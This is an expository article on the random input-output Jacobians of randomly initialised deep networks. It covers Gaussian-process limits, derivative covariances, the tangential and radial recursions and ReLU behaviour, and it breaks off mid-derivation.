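# Jacobian statistics of randomly initialised deep networks

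## What is the input-output Jacobian of a random network?

A neural network is a function made of many simple units, called neurons, and many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful. Engineers nearly always draw the starting values of the weights at random. An untrained network is therefore a random function, and drawing the weights again gives a different one.

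The input-output Jacobian J of a network is the matrix of its first derivatives at one input. The entry in row i and column a is the rate at which output i changes with input a when the other inputs are fixed. If the weights are random, J is a random matrix.

Kim and Yang (2023) note in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* that J carries information about how smooth the output is, and that it has been used to measure how well a trained network withstands noise in its input. Researchers also study J in untrained networks because training starts from a random network. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) argues that understanding this starting point gives a principled way to choose training settings that engineers would otherwise find by trial and error.

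### The network and its random weights

In a fully connected network the neurons sit in layers, and each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. It forms a weighted sum of what it receives, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. Common choices for φ are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sum before φ acts on it is the pre-activation z. For an input vector x, layer by layer:

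z⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾

z⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾φ(z⁽ˡ⁾) + b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

Here W⁽ˡ⁾ and b⁽ˡ⁾ are the weight matrix and bias vector of layer l. The output is z⁽ᴸ⁾, so the depth L is the number of weight matrices. The width N is the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σw²/N, and the biases are independent Gaussians with variance σb². Dividing by N keeps the pre-activations, which are sums of N terms, from growing with the width. In the first layer, the number of inputs usually replaces N, though conventions differ.

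That leaves two numbers to choose, σw² and σb², and the familiar initialisation schemes are particular choices of them. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) lists σw² = 1 for LeCun initialisation, σw² = 2 for He initialisation and σw² = 1/3 for the default of the PyTorch library, all with σb² = 0. The weight matrices can also be orthogonal instead of Gaussian, in which case each W is a random rotation multiplied by σw. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) compares the two.

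### J as a product of matrices

Suppose the input changes by a small vector δx. The first pre-activations change by W⁽¹⁾δx. The activation function then multiplies the change at neuron i by its own slope there, φ′(zᵢ). Put these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D⁽¹⁾, with zeros elsewhere, and the change leaving the first layer is D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾δx. The second layer multiplies this by W⁽²⁾, and so on up to the output. That is just the chain rule, and it gives

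J = W⁽ᴸ⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾

The biases do not appear in the product, but they still matter, because they shift the pre-activations and so alter the slopes. The weights enter twice: openly as the matrices W, and again through the slopes in D, which depend on all the weights below them. This double role is what makes J harder to analyse than a plain product of independent random matrices. (Papers differ about where the product begins and ends. Pennington and colleagues start from a pre-activation and finish after the last activation function, which changes the factors at the two ends and nothing in between.)

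A case small enough to do by hand has two inputs, two hidden tanh neurons, two outputs and no biases. Take

W⁽¹⁾ = [1 −1; 1 1], W⁽²⁾ = [1 1; 1 −1], x = (0.5, 0.5)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first hidden neuron computes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and about 0.42 at one, so D⁽¹⁾ has 1 and 0.42 on its diagonal. Multiplying out,

J = W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾ = [1.42 −0.58; 0.58 −1.42]

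We can check this by moving the first input from 0.5 to 0.51. Multiplying the first column of J by 0.01 gives predicted output changes of 0.0142 and 0.0058, and running the network at both inputs gives the same changes to four decimal places.

How much this J stretches a small input change depends on the change's direction. It doubles the length of a change along (1, −1) and multiplies the length of a change along (1, 1) by 0.84. These two factors are the singular values of J. In general, a matrix turns a small circle of input changes into an ellipse, or a sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the stretching factors along the axes. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, formed by exchanging its rows and columns. Here the eigenvalues are 4 and about 0.71.

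The direction (1, 1) is radial because the input (0.5, 0.5) points along it, and (1, −1) is tangential because it is at right angles to the input. In this network, a radial change affects only the second neuron, whose pre-activation is on the curved part of tanh, where the slope is low. A tangential change affects only the first neuron, whose pre-activation is where tanh is steepest.

### Errors travel back through the transpose

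A forward pass, then, carries a small input change v to the output as Jv. Training needs something that runs the other way. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts from the error u at the output (the derivative of the training loss with respect to each output) and works downwards. At each layer it multiplies by the transpose of the weight matrix and then by the slopes:

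g⁽ˡ⁾ = D⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ᵀ g⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, starting from g⁽ᴸ⁾ = u

A final multiplication by W⁽¹⁾ᵀ brings the error to the inputs, where it equals Jᵀu. In the example, u = (1, 0) represents an error in the first output only. Multiplying by W⁽²⁾ᵀ gives (1, 1), scaling by the slopes gives (1, 0.42), and multiplying by W⁽¹⁾ᵀ gives (1.42, −0.58). This is the first row of J, which lists how the first output depends on each input.

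*Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) explains that forward-mode differentiation computes J times a vector, while backpropagation computes a vector times J. A forward-mode pass can therefore compute one column of J, and a backward pass can compute one row. For a network with thousands of inputs and a single output, computing all of J takes far less computation with backpropagation.

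*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) found that very wide networks that magnify input changes also magnify errors passed backward, but its calculation treated the backward pass as if it used a fresh set of weights, independent of those in the forward pass. Caesar's proof, for a network with as many outputs as inputs, does not need that assumption. The Jacobian J and its transpose Jᵀ have the same singular values, and the components of a uniformly random direction have the same distribution along the right singular vectors of J as along the left. So for uniformly random directions v and u, the stretching factors ‖Jv‖/‖v‖ and ‖Jᵀu‖/‖u‖ have exactly the same distribution, at any width and depth and for any activation function.

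u must point in a random direction independent of the network, but a real error depends on the network's output. Caesar tested whether this matters using the errors of untrained tanh networks on images of handwritten digits, and found no difference beyond statistical error. This supports the assumption for networks at initialisation, where the final weights are also random, but the result does not carry over to trained networks.

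### Input derivatives are not weight derivatives

The word "Jacobian" causes some confusion here because it is also used for derivatives with respect to the weights. Training changes the weights, not the inputs, so it needs the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The derivatives of every output with respect to every weight form a different matrix from J, with one column per weight. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) calls this matrix the "parameter-Jacobian". In the example, J has four entries and the parameter-Jacobian has sixteen, because there are two outputs and eight weights.

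The neural tangent kernel (NTK) consists of the inner products between rows of the parameter Jacobian at two inputs. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly the outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. In very wide networks, the NTK governs gradient descent.

The two sets of derivatives are linked. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the error at the neuron the weight feeds into, multiplied by the signal entering that weight. With the error (1, 0.42) at the hidden neurons and the input (0.5, 0.5), the gradient for W⁽¹⁾ is [0.5 0.5; 0.21 0.21]. The error is a backward product like Jᵀu, but it stops before reaching the network's input. If such products shrink towards zero over many layers, the early weights receive almost no gradient.

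### Many neurons and the central limit theorem

A thousand neurons are too many to follow by hand, so we use statistics. The basic tool is covariance. For two random quantities with mean zero, covariance is the average of their product over many draws. It is positive if they tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself.

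A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Computing with infinite networks* (Williams, 1996) explains that its mean and covariance functions specify it completely. The mean is zero for the random networks here, so we only need to find the covariance.

Why should a neural network have anything to do with this? Take one hidden layer and one output. The output is a bias plus the sum over hidden neurons of Wⱼφ(zⱼ), where Wⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the output. Every hidden neuron has its own incoming weights and its own outgoing weight, so the N terms of the sum are independent and follow the same distribution. Each has mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/N. The central limit theorem applies to exactly such sums: as N grows, the total becomes Gaussian. The same holds jointly for the outputs at several inputs, and the covariance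 at inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = σw² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σb²

where z and z′ are one hidden neuron's pre-activations at the two inputs and E is the average over random weights. With several outputs, the outgoing weights of one output are independent of those of another, so their covariance is zero, and for jointly Gaussian quantities zero covariance means independence.

The same argument applies to the derivatives. The derivative of the output with respect to input a is the sum over j of Wⱼφ′(zⱼ)Wⱼₐ, where Wⱼₐ is the weight from input a to hidden neuron j. This is also a sum of N independent terms with a common distribution. *Implicit Acceleration and Feature Learning in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks* (2021) points out that the standard theorem is enough for one hidden layer.

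The analysis is harder with a second hidden layer because its neurons all take input from the same first layer. At finite width they are therefore not quite independent and not quite Gaussian, and the errors could in principle build up from layer to layer. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the outputs still become Gaussian as all the hidden widths grow together, for any fixed number of layers and any activation function that grows at most linearly. Kim and Yang extended the Gaussian limit to outputs and input derivatives jointly, for smooth activation functions.

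The infinite-width limit always means that the hidden widths go to infinity while the depth stays fixed, and only afterwards may the depth grow. How wide a finite network must be to approximate this limit depends on the case. In Williams's experiments with one input and one hidden layer, a finite network typically needed hundreds of hidden neurons to predict as well as its Gaussian process, though for some draws ten seemed sufficient.

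All these averages are over the weights, with the input fixed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) instead studies a fixed network with random inputs. The two kinds of average can differ.

### Covariance, size and spread

A random J has three properties of interest. One is the covariance of its entries, which measures whether an output that rises steeply with one input coordinate is likely to rise steeply with another. The derivative covariance H is the matrix of these covariances for a single neuron.

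Another statistic is the mean squared singular value. For a square J, it equals the sum of the squared entries divided by the number of rows, which is about 2.35 in the worked example. For a wide network of L layers whose signal variance has settled, Pennington and colleagues write it as χᴸ, where χ is the factor each layer contributes. It therefore vanishes or explodes with depth unless χ is 1.

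The mean square of the singular values does not determine their spread. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same mean square as one with singular values √2 and 0. The first preserves the length of every small change, while the second wipes out one direction, so any error pointing that way on the backward pass is lost. Pennington and colleagues use the term dynamical isometry for the condition that all the singular values lie close to 1.

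### How many inputs and outputs?

"Infinitely wide" describes the hidden layers and doesn't specify the input and output dimensions. The literature treats these dimensions in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both are called the infinite-width limit.

Matthews and colleagues, and Kim and Yang, keep the numbers of inputs and outputs fixed while the hidden layers grow. J therefore has fixed dimensions and remains random however wide the network becomes. With one input and one output, J is a single slope, which is Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. Kim and Yang use one output, so their J is a single row. In this setting, it is natural to compute the covariance of J's entries.

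Pennington and colleagues instead give the network N inputs and N outputs, matching the N neurons in each hidden layer, so J grows with the network. Each entry of J becomes negligible, with a typical size of order 1/√N, but the histogram of the N singular values approaches a fixed curve. Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomly initialized autoencoders*, proved a result of this type for ReLU networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs and hidden widths that grow in proportion. As the width and then the depth go to infinity, the growth rate per layer of the largest singular value converges with probability one to a number that depends only on σw².

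Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. For example, a classifier may have as many inputs as hidden neurons but only ten outputs. Combette and colleagues set the number of inputs equal to N and study both a fixed and a growing number of outputs, the latter motivated by large language models and vision transformers.

The number of inputs also affects the formulas. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) analyses a network with N₀ inputs and an infinitely wide hidden layer, and finds an extra term of order 1/N₀ in the mean squared size of the derivatives. The term arises because the derivative follows a different rule in the radial direction than in the tangential ones. This one direction has little effect on the average over a thousand input directions, but a large effect when there are only two or three.

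## How are a wide network's outputs and input derivatives jointly distributed?

With the numbers of inputs and outputs fixed, we can ask for the joint distribution of J's entries and the outputs. Kim and Yang answered this for a network f with one output. As the hidden widths go to infinity, the values of f and all its derivatives at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The output and its derivatives therefore form one Gaussian process with several components, and the output kernel K alone determines it:

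Cov[f(x), f(x′)] = K(x, x′)

Cov[f(x), ∂f(x′)/∂x′ₖ] = ∂K(x, x′)/∂x′ₖ

Cov[∂f(x)/∂xₐ, ∂f(x′)/∂x′ₖ] = ∂²K(x, x′)/∂xₐ∂x′ₖ

Setting x′ = x in the last line, after differentiating, gives the derivative covariance H.

These rules follow from the fact that a derivative is a limit of differences. The slope of f over a short step ε in input a is [f(x + εeₐ) − f(x)]/ε, where eₐ is the unit vector along that input. Covariance is linear, so the slope's covariance with f(x′) is [K(x + εeₐ, x′) − K(x, x′)]/ε. As ε shrinks to zero, this becomes the derivative of K with respect to xₐ. Doing the same at x′ gives the mixed second derivative.

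An example from Kim and Yang's appendix is simple enough to check by hand. It has one hidden layer with φ(z) = z², and all the weights have variance 1 before the usual division by the width. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = 2(x·x′)² + ‖x‖²‖x′‖²

Differentiating once in xₐ and once in x′ₖ, then setting x′ = x with ‖x‖ = 1, gives Hₐₖ = 8xₐxₖ, plus 4 if a = k. The derivative in any tangential direction therefore has variance 4, and the radial derivative has variance 12. Calculating the variances directly from the network gives the same values. A hidden neuron with incoming weights w has derivative 2(w·x)(w·t) in the direction t, with mean square 4E[(w·x)²(w·t)²]. For tangential t, w·x and w·t are independent standard Gaussians, so the mean square is 4. For t = x, it is 4E[(w·x)⁴] = 12.

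### What Kim and Yang assume

Kim and Yang's theorem applies to networks with Gaussian weights, no biases and equal hidden widths. The activation function φ and its first two derivatives must be Lipschitz, meaning that each changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its argument. Kim and Yang scale φ so that φ(z)² averages 1 for a standard Gaussian z, and they take inputs of length 1, though they note that any bound on the length would do. After rescaling, tanh and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) meet these conditions, but ReLU does not because its slope jumps at zero.

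Some of these assumptions are stronger than the Gaussian limit requires. At the relevant step of the proof, Kim and Yang check only that φ and φ′ grow no faster than a polynomial. They also use the same assumptions for their results on training.

### Convergence of the outputs is not enough

A wide network's outputs converge to a Gaussian process, but their derivatives need not converge to the Gaussian process obtained by differentiating that limit, even when the limit is smooth. For example, take a smooth Gaussian process on the line and add the ripple sin(Nx + U)/N, where U is a random angle. The ripple is never higher than 1/N, so it disappears from the values as N grows. But its slope is cos(Nx + U), which has amplitude 1 for every N. The slopes of the sum therefore keep an extra variance of ½ and never become Gaussian. Ruling this out for neural networks requires studying the derivatives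 themselves.

Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved that a wide network's outputs converge to a Gaussian process, but did not prove that its input derivatives converge. The result holds for almost any weight distribution with mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments, as long as the biases are Gaussian. The whole output function converges on a bounded region, not just at a finite set of inputs. For derivatives, the paper gives only a bound on the ratio of output change to input change. With probability as close to 1 as desired, this ratio stays below a constant that does not depend on the width. Such a bound does not imply that the derivatives converge, even when the outputs do. For example, as n grows, sin(nx)/n converges to zero and its slope never exceeds 1, but the slope, cos(nx), does not converge.

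*Implicit Acceleration and Feature Learning in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks* (2021) identified this difficulty and settled it for one hidden layer. Its networks are wide except for one narrow layer. During training, errors pass back to that layer through the Jacobian of the wide part above it, so the analysis requires the Jacobian's distribution. With one hidden layer, the central limit theorem gives the joint Gaussian limit directly. Bounds on the derivatives of φ then justify exchanging a derivative with an average, which shows that the covariance of the derivatives equals the derivative of the outputs' covariance.

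The authors expected deeper networks to be much harder to analyse because the input-output Jacobian did not fit the existing form of a tensor program. A tensor program is Greg Yang's formal way of writing a neural network computation as a list of steps on long vectors, with one entry per neuron. Each step either multiplies a vector by a random matrix or applies a function neuron by neuron.

Kim and Yang include the Jacobian in their program by propagating each of its columns through the network as a separate vector. For each input x, the program holds the vector of pre-activations and, for each input coordinate a, the vector of their derivatives with respect to xₐ. In the first layer these are exactly Gaussian, because the derivative of w·x with respect to xₐ is the weight wₐ. Applying the activation function φ turns a neuron's pre-activation z into φ(z) and its derivative ∂z/∂xₐ into φ′(z)∂z/∂xₐ,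 both of which depend only on values at that neuron. The next weight matrix then multiplies each of the resulting vectors in the same way.

Yang's master theorem covers programs of this kind. As the width grows, the average over a layer's neurons of any function with polynomial growth converges to a fixed number, which one can compute from the covariances in the layer before. Given everything below the last layer, the output and its derivatives are Gaussian at any width, since they are weighted sums with fresh Gaussian weights. Their covariances are averages over the last hidden layer, and those averages converge. That proves the Gaussian limit. An induction over layers, again exchanging derivatives with averages, then shows that the limiting covariances are the derivatives of K. (The next section uses the resulting layer recursion.)

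Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) state a more general limit in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, building on several earlier works. It includes biases and any fixed number of outputs, and φ need not be Lipschitz, so it covers the example with φ(z) = z². For smooth φ, the output function and its derivatives converge jointly as continuous functions on a bounded region. This matters for quantities that depend on infinitely many inputs, such as the steepest slope in a region. Kim and Yang's version does not cover such quantities because it applies to finite sets of inputs.

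Kim and Yang also compared the predicted covariances with those of real networks. They used GeLU and erf networks (erf is an S-shaped function, like tanh) with one to three hidden layers and widths from 64 to 8,192. They spread the inputs over the unit sphere in four dimensions and estimated each covariance from a million random draws. As the width grew, the largest error fell for the covariances among outputs, among derivatives and between the two. It levelled off slightly above zero, which they attributed to sampling error. The experiment did not test whether the distribution is Gaussian.

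### Different outputs have independent gradients

When the network has several outputs, each row of J is the gradient of one output. In the infinite-width limit, the rows are independent and have the same distribution. The entries within a row are generally correlated, with covariance H.

This independence holds only in the infinite-width limit. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, describe the outputs and gradients of a finite network as conditionally Gaussian. Once we fix all the weights below the last layer, the gradients of two outputs are independent Gaussians with the same covariance matrix, which depends on those weights. Weights that make this matrix large tend to make both gradients long, so the gradients' lengths are dependent even though their entries are uncorrelated. As the width grows, the matrix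 converges to H and this dependence disappears. Hanin notes that Radford Neal overlooked this point in his thesis, where the Gaussian limit for one hidden layer first appeared, and treated the outputs of a finite network as independent.

### An output and its own gradient

The kernel K also determines how an output covaries with its gradient at a single input. Let q(x) = K(x, x) be the signal variance. Because K is symmetric, it changes twice as fast when both arguments move from x in a direction v as when only one does. The covariance between f(x) and its derivative in the direction v is therefore half the derivative of q in that direction.

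Gaussian first-layer weights have no preferred direction, so q depends only on the length of x. A tangential step leaves this length unchanged to first order, so the output has zero covariance with its tangential derivatives at the same input. Since the output and these derivatives are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent.

Unlike the tangential derivatives, the radial derivative can be correlated with the output. For S-shaped activation functions, q grows with the length of the input, so the correlation is positive, and if an output is above zero, lengthening the input tends to raise it further. For one hidden layer of erf neurons with first-layer weights of variance 1, no biases and an input of length 1, the correlation between the output and its radial derivative is about 0.83. The variance of the radial derivative is a fifth of that of a tangential one, whereas with φ(z) = z² it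 was three times as large.

Bias-free ReLU networks are an extreme case, in which the output and the radial derivative at an input of length 1 have correlation 1 at any width. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales every pre-activation, and hence the output, by the same factor, so f is linear along every ray from the origin. Favaro and colleagues point out that the radial derivative at an input of length 1 therefore equals the output.

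### With many inputs, the gradient norm hardly varies

Each entry of a gradient is random, but the length of the whole gradient may be nearly the same in every draw. Suppose there are n inputs and H is h times the identity matrix. The squared norm of one output's gradient is then the sum of n independent squared Gaussians, each with mean h and variance 2h². The sum has mean nh and variance 2nh², so its standard deviation relative to its mean is

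√(2nh²)/(nh) = √(2/n)

For the 784 pixels of a standard handwritten-digit image, this is √(2/784), or about 5%. It is 71% with four inputs and 100% with two.

The condition on H holds exactly for ReLU networks with He initialisation and no biases. Favaro and colleagues find that in these networks the derivative with respect to each input coordinate has variance 2/n, at every depth and every non-zero input. The variance is the same in every direction, so H is 2/n times the identity. With n = 784 inputs, the squared gradient norm of an infinitely wide network has mean 2 and standard deviation about 0.1.

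In other cases, the derivative in the radial direction has a different variance from the derivatives in other directions. The relative variance of the squared gradient norm is twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, divided by the square of their sum. In the φ(z) = z² example, H has one eigenvalue of 12 and 783 eigenvalues of 4, so the relative standard deviation is 5.06%, compared with 5.05% if all the eigenvalues were equal. With two inputs, the corresponding figures would be 112% and 100%.

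Gradients of different outputs are also nearly perpendicular when the number of inputs, n, is large. The cosine of the angle between two independent Gaussian vectors with covariance proportional to the identity is typically about 1/√n, which is 1/28 for the digit images. In a finite network, the random covariance matrix described above also makes the gradient norm vary, and adding inputs does not remove this variation.

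### ReLU has derivatives in the limit, but rough ones

Kim and Yang's theorem leaves out ReLU, but the kernel shows what to expect. Take one hidden layer with no biases, σw² = 2 and inputs of length 1, and scale the first layer so that its pre-activations have variance 1. The kernel then depends only on the angle θ between the two inputs. In this scaling, the ReLU formula given in *Implicit Acceleration and Feature Learning in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks* becomes

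K(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π = 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π) + …

Think of the input moving around a circle of radius 1, so that f becomes a random function of one angle. The covariance between the slopes at two points θ apart is minus the second derivative of K:

−K″(θ) = 1 − 2θ/π + …

At θ = 0 this is 1, so the slope exists and has variance 1. The problem is the cubic term, which is |θ|³ because θ is a distance and cannot be negative. Its third derivative jumps at zero. A smooth activation function would give only even powers of θ.

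For small θ, the mean squared difference between the slopes at two points θ radians apart is 4θ/π. The slopes typically differ by about 0.11 at a separation of 0.01 radians, and by about 0.011 at a hundredth of that separation. This tenfold decrease matches Brownian motion, whereas the slopes of a smooth function would differ a hundred times less. The limiting function has a continuous slope, but the slope is too jagged to have a derivative.

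The jaggedness arises because a finite network's output changes slope abruptly wherever a hidden neuron switches on or off. With N hidden neurons, an arc of length θ contains Nθ/π such points on average, and the change in slope at each has mean square 4/N. The squared changes therefore add up to 4θ/π on average, whatever the width. Widening the network makes the jumps in slope smaller and more frequent without smoothing out their sum, much as a random walk with ever finer steps approaches Brownian motion.

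Nearby slopes differ more in deeper networks. With the same initialisation, each further hidden layer adds another θ³/(3π) to the expansion, so with m hidden layers the mean squared difference between nearby slopes is about 4mθ/π. The variance of the slope remains 1.

The joint Gaussian limit has been proved for ReLU networks, for outputs and first derivatives at a finite set of non-zero inputs. Favaro and colleagues bound the distance between the joint distribution of these quantities in a finite network and its Gaussian limit, and the bound goes to zero as the width grows. The bound requires that none of the quantities be an exact combination of the others in the limit. A bias-free ReLU network violates this condition if the quantities include both the output and the full gradient at an input, because the output determines the radial derivative. One can leave out the radial derivative and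 recover it from the output afterwards. The input zero remains an exception because a bias-free ReLU network generally has a kink there.

The bottleneck work instead replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, and sharpened the approximation after taking the width to infinity. This gives the right covariances, but taking the limits in that order does not by itself show that the derivatives of actual ReLU networks converge.

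### Conditioning on observed derivatives

A Gaussian process can model an unknown function, and conditioning on measured values narrows down the possibilities. Kim and Yang point out that the joint distribution lets one condition on measured derivatives in the same way. The usual Gaussian formulas apply, with derivatives of K in the appropriate places.

The ReLU process on the circle gives a compact example. Suppose we know the value y and the slope s at angle zero. The two are independent, so their contributions to the prediction at angle θ simply add:

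predicted f(θ) = y K(θ) + s (π − θ) sin θ/π

Near θ = 0, the conditional mean is approximately the tangent line y + sθ. Further away, both terms shrink towards the prior mean of zero. At θ = 0.5, knowing only the value leaves a variance of 0.21, and knowing the slope as well reduces it to 0.04.

For a finite network, the corresponding calculation starts from random weights and gives more probability to those that fit the measurements. Celli and Peccati proved that the resulting distribution of outputs and derivatives approaches that of the Gaussian process, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The measurements may include derivatives if they are noisy enough for the likelihood to be bounded and continuous. For derivative measurements, their result requires a smoother activation function than ReLU.

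## How is the derivative covariance computed layer by layer?

The derivative covariance H is a second derivative of the output kernel K. In a deep network, it is easier to compute H alongside K, one layer at a time, than to differentiate the full expression for K by hand, which soon becomes unmanageable because K is a series of nested averages. For a single input, the layer-by-layer method tracks only four numbers per layer, whatever the input dimension.

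Below, a prime on K, q, g or H marks its value at the next layer. As before, φ′ is the derivative of φ and x′ is a second input.

### The output kernel

The kernel formula for one hidden layer also describes the step from any hidden layer to the next. Fix all the weights up to some hidden layer, and let uⱼ and vⱼ be the pre-activations of its neuron j at the inputs x and x′. For a neuron in the next layer, the covariance of its pre-activations at the two inputs is then

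σw² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(uⱼ)φ(vⱼ) + σb²

This still depends on the weights below, but only through an average over N neurons. Hanin showed that the neurons of a wide layer depend on each other so weakly that the law of large numbers applies to such averages. As the width grows, the average settles at its expected value:

K′(x, x′) = σw² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σb²

Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K(x, x) and K(x′, x′), and covariance K(x, x′). With N₀ inputs, the recursion starts from K(x, x′) = σw² x·x′/N₀ + σb² at the first layer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives the same recursion with a correction of order 1/N at finite width. It also notes that the averages are no harder for a large dataset, because each entry of K needs only a two-dimensional integral, or a one-dimensional integral if the two inputs are the same.

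If the weights are non-Gaussian, the second layer's kernel in Hanin's recursion depends on the shape of their distribution. This is because a first-layer neuron sums only N₀ terms, and N₀ stays fixed, so the distribution of its pre-activation still depends on that shape. The later steps of the recursion depend only on the variances.

For some activation functions the average has a closed form. If φ is the sine function, the product of two sines is half the difference of two cosines, and the mean of the cosine of a Gaussian with variance s is e^(−s/2). This gives

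K′(x, x′) = σw² e^(−(q(x) + q(x′))/2) sinh K(x, x′) + σb²

### Adding the derivatives

Write uₐ for the derivative of u with respect to xₐ, and vₖ for the derivative of v with respect to x′ₖ. A neuron in the next layer has the derivative Σⱼ Wⱼφ′(uⱼ)uⱼₐ. The weights are the ones that multiply φ(uⱼ) in the neuron's value, so the argument above applies unchanged. Writing z(x) for the next layer's pre-activation, we get

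Cov[z(x), z(x′)] = σw² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σb²

Cov[∂z(x)/∂xₐ, z(x′)] = σw² E[φ′(u)uₐ φ(v)]

Cov[∂z(x)/∂xₐ, ∂z(x′)/∂x′ₖ] = σw² E[φ′(u)uₐ φ′(v)vₖ]

Kim and Yang collect these covariances in one matrix for each pair of inputs, with one row and column for the value and one for each input coordinate. With four input coordinates, the matrix is five-by-five. Each layer's matrix determines the next. Their networks have no biases. A bias would add σb² to the first line and nothing to the others, because its derivative with respect to the input is zero.

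Differentiating the first line gives the other two. The derivative with respect to xₐ turns φ(u) into φ′(u)uₐ, and the derivative with respect to x′ₖ then turns φ(v) into φ′(v)vₖ. Moving the derivative inside the average needs proof, because the inputs enter the average through the covariance of u and v and don't appear explicitly in φ(u)φ(v).

Kim and Yang solve this by writing u and v as combinations of standard Gaussians whose distribution is fixed, so the inputs affect only the coefficients. Differentiating the coefficients gives a Gaussian that has the right covariances with u and v but may have less variance than the neuron's true derivative. They add an independent, mean-zero Gaussian to make up the difference. This does not change the average, because each derivative appears in the average only to the first power. In the first layer, the claim amounts to differentiating x·x′, and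 for each later layer it follows from the layer below.

### One input: splitting each derivative in two

Now set x′ = x, so that u and v are the same variable z. Three quantities describe a neuron: its signal variance q, the vector g of covariances between z and its derivatives zₐ, and the derivative covariance H. The recursion becomes

g′ₐ = σw² E[φ(z)φ′(z)zₐ]

H′ₐₖ = σw² E[φ′(z)² zₐzₖ]

The second average involves three correlated Gaussians, but it reduces to averages over z alone. Split each derivative into a multiple of z and a remainder:

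zₐ = (gₐ/q) z + rₐ

The covariance of z with rₐ is gₐ − (gₐ/q)q = 0. Since the variables are jointly Gaussian, rₐ is independent of z. The covariance of rₐ with rₖ is Hₐₖ − gₐgₖ/q.

Multiplying out zₐzₖ gives four terms. The two that contain a single remainder average to zero. The other two give

H′ = χ(H − ggᵀ/q) + σw² E[φ′(z)²z²] ggᵀ/q²

where χ = σw² E[φ′(z)²] is the layer factor.

In the formula for g′, only the part proportional to z survives, so g′ = g · σw² E[φ(z)φ′(z)z]/q. The factor multiplying g is the derivative of q′ with respect to q. To see this, write z as √q times a standard Gaussian. Increasing q then changes φ(z)² at the rate φ(z)φ′(z)z/q. Hence

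g′ = g · (dq′/dq)

This agrees with the previous section, where g was half the gradient of q with respect to the input. The chain rule multiplies that gradient by dq′/dq at each layer.

### Tangential and radial directions

Because q depends only on the length of the input, g points along x. For a unit vector t perpendicular to x, the terms in ggᵀ vanish, and

tᵀH′t = χ · tᵀHt

Each layer multiplies the variance of every tangential derivative by χ. The bias variance affects χ only by changing q.

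The radial direction has its own recursion. Let h be the variance of the derivative along x, and γ the component of g in that direction. Then

h′ = χ(h − γ²/q) + σw² E[φ′(z)²z²] γ²/q²

The two terms correspond to changes in the length and direction of the layer's vector of pre-activations. In a wide layer, covariances are averages over neurons, so splitting each derivative also splits the change in this vector into a part proportional to z, which changes its length, and a remainder, which turns it. A small tangential step in the input only turns the vector. A radial step changes its length and, with a curved φ, usually also turns it, because some neurons respond more than others. In later layers, this turning component behaves like a tangential change, and each layer multiplies its mean square by χ.

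Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, call dq′/dq the parallel susceptibility and χ the perpendicular susceptibility. The parallel susceptibility is the factor by which g changes, not the factor for the radial variance h. The quantity g measures only how the length of the pre-activation vector responds, while h also includes how the vector turns.

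An integration by parts gives the relation between the two susceptibilities, which Schoenholz and colleagues use in the form

dq′/dq = χ + σw² E[φ(z)φ″(z)]

For tanh, φ and φ″ always have opposite signs, so dq′/dq is smaller than χ.

χ can also be derived from two inputs of the same length, without differentiating with respect to the input. If the inputs are a small distance ε apart, the mean squared difference between their pre-activations is ε²tᵀHt, which equals 2(q − K). Differentiating K′ with respect to K at fixed q gives σw² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], which is χ when the inputs coincide. The gap q − K is therefore multiplied by χ at each layer. Schoenholz and colleagues define χ this way, as the slope of the map from one layer's correlation to the next.

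### ReLU leaves H unchanged

ReLU with σw² = 2 and no biases gives a quick check. The slope is 1 for half the neurons and 0 for the rest, so χ = 2 · ½ = 1. The average of φ′(z)²z² is q/2, and the last term of the recursion becomes ggᵀ/q. This cancels the term subtracted in the bracket:

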